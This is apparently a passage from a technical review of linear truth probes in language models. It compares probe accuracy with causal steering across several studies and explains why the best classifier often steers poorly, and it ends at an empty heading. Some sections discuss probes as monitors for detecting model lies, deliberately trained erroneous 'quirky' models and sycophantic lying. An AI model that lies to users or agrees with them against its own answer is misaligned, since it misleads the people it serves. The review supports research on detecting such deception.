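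Accuracy ruled out one rival explanation more clearly than intervention did. The probes might have detected likely text instead of truth, since true statements are often likelier than false ones. But for statements about what a Spanish word does *not* mean, LLaMA-2-70B generally assigned higher probability to the false ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these scored below chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Intervention gave a less clear result, because steering along the directions from these probes also changed the model's answers.

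Both tests can also fail to distinguish truth from a feature that correlates with it. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they can't separate truth from features like "commonly believed". If all the true statements in the data are commonly believed and none of the false ones are, a direction for common belief will classify the statements perfectly, and it may also steer the model's answers in the same way as a direction for truth.

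*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the requirements more formally. Under its criteria, which draw partly on those Levinstein and Herrmann proposed for belief, a truth probe must be accurate on new examples, remain accurate on other topics, and read something the model uses to compute its output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already set a stricter version of the last requirement for a method that reads a model's developing prediction from its middle layers. Directions that affect the method's prediction should affect the model's output in the same way. If a change to an activation doubles the probability that the method assigns to "dog", the model's own probability for "dog" should rise similarly. For a truth probe, steering would have to change the answers as one would expect if the model now took the statement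 to be true, rather than merely disrupt them.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the most general case for causal evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. Here, $h$ denotes the activations at some layer and $y$ denotes whether the model refuses.

- **Association:** do the activations predict refusal? In symbols, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. An accurate probe shows this.
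- **Intervention:** does replacing the activations with others change how often the model refuses? This concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. Steering, ablation and patching provide evidence of this kind.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that the model answered, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. For example, an earlier layer might encode something that affects both $h$ and the refusal by separate routes. A probe on $h$ would then predict refusal accurately, yet changing $h$ would not affect the refusal.

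This supports the first premise, but Joshi and colleagues are just as cautious about steering. A direction that reliably makes a model more honest can be used to control its honesty. Showing that the model itself represents honesty along that direction requires more evidence, because the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model's normal processing doesn't use. They would want evidence that the effect carries over to other data, is specific to the concept, and fits with the rest of the model's computation.

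In a comparison of wording with evidence in 50 interpretability papers, about half of the 186 claims examined could be read as stronger than the evidence justified. That count depends on reading verbs like "encodes" as causal claims, which the papers' researchers may not have intended.

### Burns's defence of accuracy

In a comment on Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, defended accuracy rather than making the causal reply. Roger had counted a probe as truth-like if its loss was low on new questions. Burns agreed that the loss was interesting but thought accuracy was "quite a bit more important overall". Burns saw CCS as a way to sort statements into two clusters, with the ultimate aim of finding a direction that gives correct answers to questions humans cannot answer. Because CCS needs no labels, those questions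 could be included in the data used to fit the probe, so Burns saw little need for a separate set of test questions.

Roger and Burns also disagreed about how many truth directions a model has. Roger ran CCS 20 times on the same data, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. He concluded that it might be hard to tell which probe matched the model's beliefs. Burns replied that if all 20 sorted the statements into roughly the same two groups, they were equivalent for practical purposes.

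Roger gave a toy example in which accuracy cannot be used to choose between coordinates. Every true statement is at the point $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$, so each coordinate on its own separates the two groups perfectly. An intervention might distinguish the coordinates, because changing one leaves the rest as they were. Burns accepted that CCS was ill-suited to ablation experiments.

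The second premise has little force against this position. Burns agreed that nobody had shown CCS to find a model's beliefs, and doubted that models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense. A probe that gives correct answers would be valuable either way. But nobody can measure accuracy on questions that nobody can answer. As a partial substitute, Burns has suggested looking at how confident a probe is on such questions. A feature for "what a human would say" should be near 50%, while a feature for what a superhuman model takes to be true should be near 0% or 100%. This assumes that people are unsure about hard questions, but they are confident and wrong about many of them.

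### Monitoring a model and understanding it

Whether a probe needs to pass a causal test depends partly on what it is for. A barometer helps people forecast rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. A monitor that flags a model's lies likewise only has to classify the activations correctly. Anyone who wants to explain why the model lied, or to stop it lying by editing its activations, needs to know what information the model used. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that classification requires researchers to identify less of a model's internal structure than steering does.

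Joshi and colleagues think causal evidence matters for monitoring too, because it helps predict when a monitor will fail. They are arguing against the pragmatic approach to interpretability that Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen practice tasks. They reply that success on a practice task carries over to the real task only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the practice task but fail the real one. For example, some of the probes that Jayabahu fitted only on honest answers failed almost completely on lies. But better test data exposed that failure without any intervention, so the reply supports varied testing at least as much as causal testing.

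Testing a probe on varied data requires labels, and labels for lies are hard to get. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that measuring a deception detector's reliability requires examples that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but probably insufficient on their own. The case for relying on accuracy is therefore weakest for deception detection, the task for which a monitor would be most useful.

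Intervention has an advantage here, because an experimenter can push activations along a direction and see whether the answer changes without knowing which answer is right. The change still doesn't show which answer is true, and it isn't always obvious what change to expect. In Jayabahu's game, a model that lies to rivals should say 0 when it is made to "believe" that the secret bit is 1. To interpret the result, the experimenter must already know how the model gets from what it believes to what it says.

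### What the critics would accept

Farquhar and colleagues were interested in methods that don't need labels for much the same reason. As systems become stronger, it gets easier to measure how well they perform than to know why they act as they do. After their experiments with CCS, they set a minimum standard for claims to have found a model's knowledge. The feature they identify must not also match properties unrelated to knowledge, and it must be the knowledge of this particular agent, not knowledge in general.

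An intervention alone can't show whether a representation tracks the truth or something correlated with it. If a model tends to repeat an expert's opinion, changing its representation of that opinion will change its answers. Distinguishing the opinion from the truth still requires cases where the expert is wrong.

The second requirement is harder to meet because a capable model may represent what many other agents would say, and some of these may know as much as the model does. One could even be a copy of the model that is wrong only on the point at issue. It would be as consistent as the model, and as confident on questions beyond human ability, so Burns's confidence check wouldn't exclude it. So far this worry is mostly conceptual. When the critics tested whether CCS would pick up the mistaken beliefs of people with particular political views, the resulting probes were inconsistent and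 inaccurate.

The second requirement may also not make sense for every model. In the online discussion of the critics' paper, one commenter objected that a model trained only to predict human text has no knowledge of its own, just simulations of human writers. Another replied that such a model would still benefit from tracking reality separately from what people believe. For example, if children in a story go to the kitchen for cookies that their father has secretly eaten, they expect to find cookies, but a good prediction of the next line has them find none. It would also be simpler for the model to keep one account of reality and store each character's beliefs as small departures from it. If models work this way, an intervention could help test for the second requirement. Changing the shared account should change what most characters say, while changing one character's beliefs should mainly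 affect that character.

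## Steering experiments with truth directions

Marks and Tegmark tried to make language models label false statements as true and true statements as false by adding a truth direction to the models' activations. The result depends a good deal on where they added the direction and how much they added.

### Where to push

Even a short prompt produces hundreds of activations, so Marks and Tegmark used their patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto to narrow down which ones to study. The statement about Chicago followed two labelled examples, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE).

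Swaps mattered in three places, and the researchers steered the group of activations at the end of the statement, over its last word and the punctuation mark. They ruled out the other two places. The activations over the city's name probably encoded which city it was. The last position of the prompt already contained the answer, since feeding its activations straight into the model's output step gave words like "true" and "TRUE", so steering there would only overwrite the answer.

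This group appeared in LLaMA-2-13B for several kinds of statement. In LLaMA-2-70B it appeared for statements about cities but not about Spanish words. The steering tests used statements about Spanish words, so the 70B results are harder to interpret.

### How far to push

A probe's direction has no natural length, so Marks and Tegmark needed a rule for scaling it. They chose the length at which adding the direction to the average false statement gives it the same probe score as the average true statement. Let $w$ be the probe's weights and let $\delta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. The steering vector is $c\,w$, where

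$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{false}} + c\,w) = w \cdot \mu_{\text{true}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{w \cdot w}$$

For difference in means, $w$ is $\delta$, so $c = 1$ and the steering vector is $\delta$. For any other direction, the vector is shorter than $\delta$ by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees it is half as long. Logistic regression can end up at a wide angle to $\delta$ because its direction tilts away from other features in the data. Differences in steering effect between methods under this rule therefore partly reflect the lengths of their vectors.

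They fitted the probes on plain statements, with no examples in front, and added the scaled direction to every activation in the chosen group.

### Measuring the effect

The test was out of distribution because the directions came from statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, while the steered statements had the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." Each prompt began with two labelled examples, one false ("fruta" means "goat") and one true ("carne" means "meat"), and ended with a new statement for the model to label.

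For each group of statements, Marks and Tegmark averaged the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call this average $D_{\text{true}}$ for true statements, $D_{\text{false}}$ for false ones, and $D^{*}_{\text{false}}$ for false ones after steering. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) for turning false into true is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

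Suppose that the average is +0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that steering raises the false ones to +0.5. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{0.5 - (-0.6)}{0.8 - (-0.6)} = \frac{1.1}{1.4} \approx 0.79$$

A normalized indirect effect (NIE) of 0 means that steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels the steered statements as confidently as it labels real examples of the other kind. Values slightly above 1 are possible. Adding the direction to false statements closed 79% of the gap. The measure averages probabilities, so this figure is not the share of answers that changed. The opposite test subtracted the direction from true statements and swapped the roles of true and false in the formula.

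Intermediate NIE values are ambiguous because steering may simply damage the model, so that it gives almost no probability to either TRUE or FALSE. The difference would then be 0 for every statement. With the numbers above, the NIE would be 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, for false statements and 0.8/1.4, or 0.57, for true ones. These two values sum to 1 whatever the starting averages are. Damage alone may therefore explain the results unless the two NIEs sum to well over 1, which is evidence that steering did something more. The NIE also measures only the effect on the label of the steered statement, not on other statements that depend on it.

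### Equal accuracy, unequal steering

These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | NIE, false to true | NIE, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
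| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Probes fitted by the three methods on the same true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference-in-means probes steered the model far better. With the invented averages above, an NIE of 0.33 would raise the average for false statements only from −0.6 to −0.14, so the model would still lean towards FALSE. An NIE of 0.85 would raise it to +0.59. The two NIEs for difference in means on cities sum to 1.82, which damage to the model can't explain.

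In the number comparisons, accurate probes did not always give directions that steered the model well. All three methods gave probes that were over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements, but adding the logistic regression direction had almost no effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate but lowered the NIEs for difference in means from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and had no explanation for it. With cities, adding negated statements improved both accuracy and steering.

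The advantage of difference in means appears mostly in the smaller model. In LLaMA-2-70B, with directions from statements about cities and their negations, the NIEs for making the model treat false statements as true were 0.61 for logistic regression, 0.55 for CCS and 0.81 for difference in means. For making it treat true statements as false, the NIEs were 1.00, 0.96 and 0.95, so all three methods had almost the full effect.

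The main strength of this experiment is that it tested steering on an unfamiliar kind of statement. However, it didn't compare the truth directions with random ones or check whether steering damaged the model's output in other ways. The weak results for logistic regression show that not every vector added at these positions changes the answers, but those vectors may have been much shorter, which could explain their weak effect.

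### A direction from probable text

The last row of the table weakens the case for treating successful steering as evidence that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. None of the passages was a true or false statement. One began as a market report on sweaters, and another as a question about Python. Subtracting the average activation of the improbable endings from that of the probable ones gave a direction that steered LLaMA-2-13B's answers about Spanish words with NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54.

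They describe this as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. That isn't quite right for this model, because the baseline steered false statements much better than the difference-in-means direction from the number comparisons (0.70 against 0.26), and true statements about equally well. The baseline's NIEs for false and true statements sum to 1.24, so damage alone probably isn't the cause. In LLaMA-2-70B the NIEs were 0.68 and 0.27, and damage alone could produce that total.

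The probe built from this direction classified truth poorly overall but was accurate on the Spanish statements. True statements in that dataset are nearly always more probable than false ones, and the correlation between truth and log-probability is 0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this correlation may be why the direction steered so well. In the prompt's labelled examples, too, the true statement, that "carne" means "meat", is the more probable one. A model could therefore do well by labelling probable text TRUE.

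This explanation is reasonable, but they offer it tentatively and list the result among their open questions. It also doesn't explain why logistic regression on the same passages gave a direction with almost no effect, although a shorter steering vector might partly account for that.

A natural check would be to steer the model on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation between truth and text probability is −0.89. If the labelled examples were also negated, a model that relied on plausibility would learn to answer TRUE for improbable text, so adding the probable-text direction should push it towards FALSE, while adding a truth direction should still push it towards TRUE. The published steering results cover only the affirmative statements, where both explanations predict the same result. A high NIE on these statements is therefore good evidence that the model's answers depend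 on a direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction represents truth.

### Comparing with random directions

A slightly earlier experiment had some of the missing controls. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make LLaMA-7B give more truthful answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. They found that probes on the model's activations could identify true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model produced them.

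They steered attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from one token to another. First they fitted a separate linear probe to each head's output over the last token of a question and answer. The best of these probes was 83.3% accurate, while many did no better than chance. They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them. As the model wrote its answer, they changed each chosen head's output $x$ at every token:

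$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Two versions of GPT-3, tuned for the purpose, judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Li and colleagues multiplied the two scores, because a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. They also measured how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, using a quantity called KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. For each kind of direction, they searched separately for the best strength:

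| Direction added | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

Difference in means again did best, and random directions had almost no effect on truthfulness. But the random directions also left the model's predictions almost unchanged. The comparison therefore shows only that a small random push doesn't make answers more truthful. It doesn't test a random push as disruptive as the difference-in-means one.

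The gain was about 12 points for written answers but only 3 for multiple choice, where the model must rank a truthful answer above the false ones. Steering may therefore work partly by changing how the model phrases its answers, for example by making them more cautious, and less by changing the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Stronger steering did make the model output "I have no comment" more often.

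Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA to three other question sets without changing them. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). The directions therefore captured something more general than the quirks of TruthfulQA.

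A better score doesn't show that steering changed which statements the model represents as true. When each method could use 5% of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt raised the combined score to 49.5%, and steering raised it to 43.5%. Both methods may simply make the model's answers resemble those of a careful person. Li and colleagues wanted more truthful output, so it hardly mattered to them whether steering changed the model's representation of truth or only its style of answering.

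### Telling a reversal from a breakdown

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used an intervention whose effect is easier to distinguish from damage. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model answering for Bob should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 of these models across 12 tasks, using eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

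Instead of adding a fixed vector, they reflected each activation $h$ to the opposite side of the average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big((h - \mu) \cdot w\big)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. An activation that lies 3 units above the average along $w$ ends up 3 units below it, and the components at right angles to $w$ stay the same. A single operation therefore swaps "true" and "false", without requiring a choice of strength.

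They then used AUROC to measure how well the model's answers in Bob's prompts matched the answers Bob should give. If the model relies on the direction, reflection should reverse its answers and push the AUROC below 0.5, towards 0. If reflection just breaks the model, the AUROC should be around 0.5.

Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction affected the answers much more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, a related classifier. In early layers, however, every method left the AUROC at a seemingly random level. Mallen and colleagues think the reflection probably produced activations unlike any the model normally has. Each experiment used 300 examples. The researchers compared their probes with random ones when testing classification but not interventions.

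The effect was also fairly small in the middle layers, which is odd because the probes worked best there. Probes fitted on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts in these layers, even though the model gave the wrong one. In later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues suggest that reflecting an activation in an earlier layer may cause errors that build up over the remaining layers and hide the real effect.

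The weak effect in the middle layers may have another explanation. To answer as Bob, a model must determine whether a sum has the wrong first digit, but it may not need to determine whether the sum is correct. Reversing a representation of the truth would then change Bob's answers little, so we would expect a weak effect from a probe that tracks the truth regardless of who is speaking. The test measures how well a direction controls Bob's answers, which a truth direction need not do.

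### A study in which difference in means came last

These three studies found that difference in means steers better than the weights of an ordinary classifier. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found the reverse in a larger experiment with 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment tested each model on statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings, for a total of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

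The steering took place before the statement was complete. Take "The city of Riga is located in", for which the correct ending is "Latvia". The researchers pushed the activation over the last of these words forwards or backwards along a truth direction. After each push, they recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, $\Delta_c$, and of a random ending with the same number of tokens, $\Delta_r$. The effect specific to the correct ending is

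$$\beta = (\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_c^{-}) - (\Delta_r^{+} - \Delta_r^{-})$$

Suppose the forward push raises the correct ending by 0.5 and the random one by 0.2, and the backward push lowers them by 0.3 and 0.1. Then $\beta = (0.5 + 0.3) - (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5$. This difference-in-differences design removes one kind of general disturbance to the output, a change that affects all endings alike.

To compare models, the researchers divided $\beta$ by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained and took the absolute value. They call the result a normalised interaction effect and also abbreviate it to NIE, but it isn't a share of a gap, and nobody should compare its values with those of Marks and Tegmark. They used two strengths, the larger of which was three times the smaller:

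| Method | Effect, smaller push | Effect, larger push | Combinations with a significant effect, larger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Truth and polarity probe | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

A support vector machine is another standard linear classifier. The truth and polarity probe fits one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is negated. The researchers' own method, sAwMIL, uses activations from the whole statement, learns which tokens matter, and treats statements about invented places or medicines as neither true nor false.

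Difference in means may have done so badly here because this experiment steered unfinished statements, whereas Marks and Tegmark steered finished ones and looked at the model's verdict on them. An unfinished statement isn't yet true or false, and the outcome here is the next word, so a direction found at the end of statements may not represent the same thing one step earlier. That could favour sAwMIL, which also learns from earlier tokens, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the truth and polarity probe came close to sAwMIL even though it learns only from final tokens. Steering strengths also differed, and because both studies set them separately for each probe, neither compared directions at equal length.

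The random endings are also a rather weak control. A direction that makes the model favour country names, or just makes it more confident in its first choice, would raise the likelihood of "Latvia" relative to a random token without having anything to do with truth. This is much the same problem as with the probable-text direction. Taking the absolute value adds another problem, because a direction that made correct endings less likely when pushed towards "true" would count as a success. The comparison included no random directions. Each direction was also steered on the kind of statement used to find it, so transfer to new topics was tested only for classification.

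In another mismatch between accuracy and steering, the truth and polarity probe steered almost as well as sAwMIL but classified statements less accurately, particularly on new topics. The researchers suggest that the probe's direction affects the output but is noisy.

### General and specific truth directions

A model may have more than one truth direction to steer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models contain many, ranging from some that work for almost any kind of statement to others that work for only one kind. Their data included definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as several kinds of lying. One kind was sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

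They found the general directions by fitting each probe on all the kinds of statement together, using the same repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used on grammar. Then they fitted probes on one kind of statement at a time. Most of these directions classified their own kind well but were close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first general direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind.

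For the steering test they used a smaller model, Llama-8B, and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, which they hadn't used to find the directions. They paired each correct answer $a^{+}$ with a wrong answer $a^{-}$ of the same type, so that a question about a person had another person's name as its wrong answer. This is a stricter comparison than a random token, since a direction that merely favours names would raise both answers. They measured how much steering changed

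$$\log P(a^{+} \mid q) - \log P(a^{-} \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question. The 14 specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, a correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one with the specific directions, and about 7% less likely with the general one.

These effects were small, and largest where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer. There, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Steering had little effect where the model preferred the wrong answer. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing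 its answers.

They offer two explanations for the general direction's poor performance. One is that part of the data used to find it was sycophantic lying, which has little to do with trivia questions. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The other is that the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, and that a probe can read this blend but the model never uses it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but fitting a general direction without the sycophancy data might.

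Ying and colleagues did not test random directions or check the quality of the generated text, and they report only one steering strength. The lack of random directions matters more for effects this small than for an NIE of 0.85, because an arbitrary vector of the same length might also shift the difference by a few hundredths. The ranking of specific over general directions is therefore tentative. If it is correct, a direction that can classify many kinds of statement may be useful for monitoring a model but the wrong choice for steering it to answer a factual question correctly.

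## Why the best classifier is often a weak steering direction

Accuracy and steering can rank the same directions in opposite orders, even if the model uses the truth of a statement. The activations for true and false statements differ on average along one direction, but a classifier is often more accurate if it tilts away from that direction to cancel noise. Steering along the tilted direction usually wastes part of the intervention.

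### How a classifier cancels noise

Let $d$ be the difference in means, and let $S$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary among statements with the same truth value. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers in the activation, and its other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives true and false statements average scores that differ by $w \cdot d$, while the scores within each group have variance $w^\top S w$. The best linear classifier makes the difference large relative to the variance, so it maximises

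$$\frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top S w}$$

The solution is Fisher's linear discriminant, $w = S^{-1}d$. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression converges to the same direction given enough data. This direction matches $d$ only if the noise along $d$ is uncorrelated with the noise perpendicular to it.

Take an activation with just two numbers. True statements are one unit higher on the first number, on average, and no different on the second. Both numbers have variance 1 within each group, and their covariance is 0.9:

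$$d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}d = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The length of $w$ doesn't affect the ranking of statements, so the best classifier is $(1, -0.9)$, about 42 degrees from $d$. On its own, the second number carries no information about truth. But it moves almost in step with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19. With normal distributions, the AUROC is

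$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top S w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$ for $d$ and $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.38}) = 0.95$ for the classifier.

The order reverses for steering. A push of length one along the classifier is $(0.74, -0.67)$, which moves the activation only 0.74 along $d$. The rest of the push changes the second number, which doesn't differ between true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule also shortens the push to length 0.74, so the activation moves only 0.55 along $d$.

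Researchers who study brain recordings have met the same problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, while an activation pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In one of the paper's examples, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors equally strong weights. A surgeon who used those weights to locate the source of the signal could operate in the wrong place.

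Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the data, $S_x$, recovers the direction of its pattern. If a share $\pi$ of the statements is true, then $S_x = S + \pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top$, and

$$S_x S^{-1}d = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,d^\top S^{-1}d\big)\,d$$

The bracket is a single number, so the best classifier's pattern is $d$. In the example, with half the statements true, the first entry of $S_x$ is 1.25 instead of 1, and multiplying $(1, -0.9)$ by $S_x$ gives $(0.44, 0)$.

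### What the later layers respond to

Moving the activations along $d$ affects the model's output only if its later layers respond to that movement. Suppose those layers estimate a statement's truth with their own weighted sum of the activations, with weight vector $r$. A push $u$ changes that sum by $r \cdot u$. The table shows the change for four possible readouts $r$ in the two-number example, with every vector scaled to length one.

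| Direction of the model's readout | Effect of a push along $d$ | Effect of a push along the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| (1, 2) | 0.45 | −0.27 |

If the model's readout of truth had the same weights as the best classifier, a push along the classifier would have the largest effect. Experimenters usually don't know the readout direction $r$. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has proved that $d$ is the safest choice in that case. Any linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must satisfy $r \cdot d > 0$, so a push along $d$ always moves it the right way. For every other direction, some such readout would move the wrong way, as in the last row. The guarantee applies only to linear readouts and covers the sign of the effect but not its size, which may be tiny.

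The proof also holds when the model uses a different feature from the one labeled, as long as the best linear predictor of that feature also beats a constant guess on the labels. So $d$ is dependable for steering but poor for distinguishing truth from its correlates.

### Testing the directions in between

Earlier experiments compared $d$ with a fitted classifier, often without making the two pushes equally disruptive. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous family of directions between them:

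$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives the covariance a strong influence, and a large one brings the direction close to $d$. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per number in the activation. In the two-number example $\tau$ is 1, and the family looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle to $d$ | AUROC | Movement along $d$ |
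|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| $\tau$ | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| $10\tau$ | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In a real model, each activation vector has thousands of entries, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than entries to estimate $S$. The directions they computed with the smallest $\lambda$ therefore differ from the true Fisher discriminant, and a moderate $\lambda$ gives a direction that classifies better.

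They used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and chose a layer slightly less than halfway through each. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from the true and false answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured how steering changed the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews. They followed the opening of a review with "Overall, the experience was" and measured how much steering raised the odds of positive words like "great" relative to negative ones.

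Before comparing effects, they scaled each push to change the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. This prevented a direction from showing a larger effect merely because it disturbed the model more, a possibility that Li and colleagues' comparison had not ruled out.

For both concepts and in all three models, the best classifier had a $\lambda$ of $\tau$ or $3\tau$ and an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The AUROC of $d$ was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much nearer to $d$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered far less than $d$ did:

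| Model | Steering effect relative to $d$ | Effect predicted from the angle to $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Gemma | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The prediction in the last column assumes that only movement along $d$ changes the answers. The classifier directions were about 63 to 76 degrees from $d$, a much wider angle than in the two-number example. With side effects matched, pushes along them could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this wasn't enough to make up for the angle. Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured steering curves correlated at 0.91 or higher in every model and for both concepts. That is good evidence for the geometric explanation, although the predicted sizes were sometimes well off. The predicted sizes for Gemma were all too low because its $d$ contains a large component that neither classifies nor steers.

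Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of 14. The best steering directions lay closer to $d$ than the best classifiers did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the two ranges overlapped slightly in four of these. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where steering along $d$ slightly lowered the margin. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent.

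The two kinds of direction also differed in how well they transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from each model's activations to the others' on neutral text. Transferred classifiers kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own classifier, while transferred differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

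The truthfulness data for these results came only from TruthfulQA, and a margin can rise without changing the model's answer. Pushes with equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences may also disrupt the test questions unequally.

### Cases where the classifier steers well

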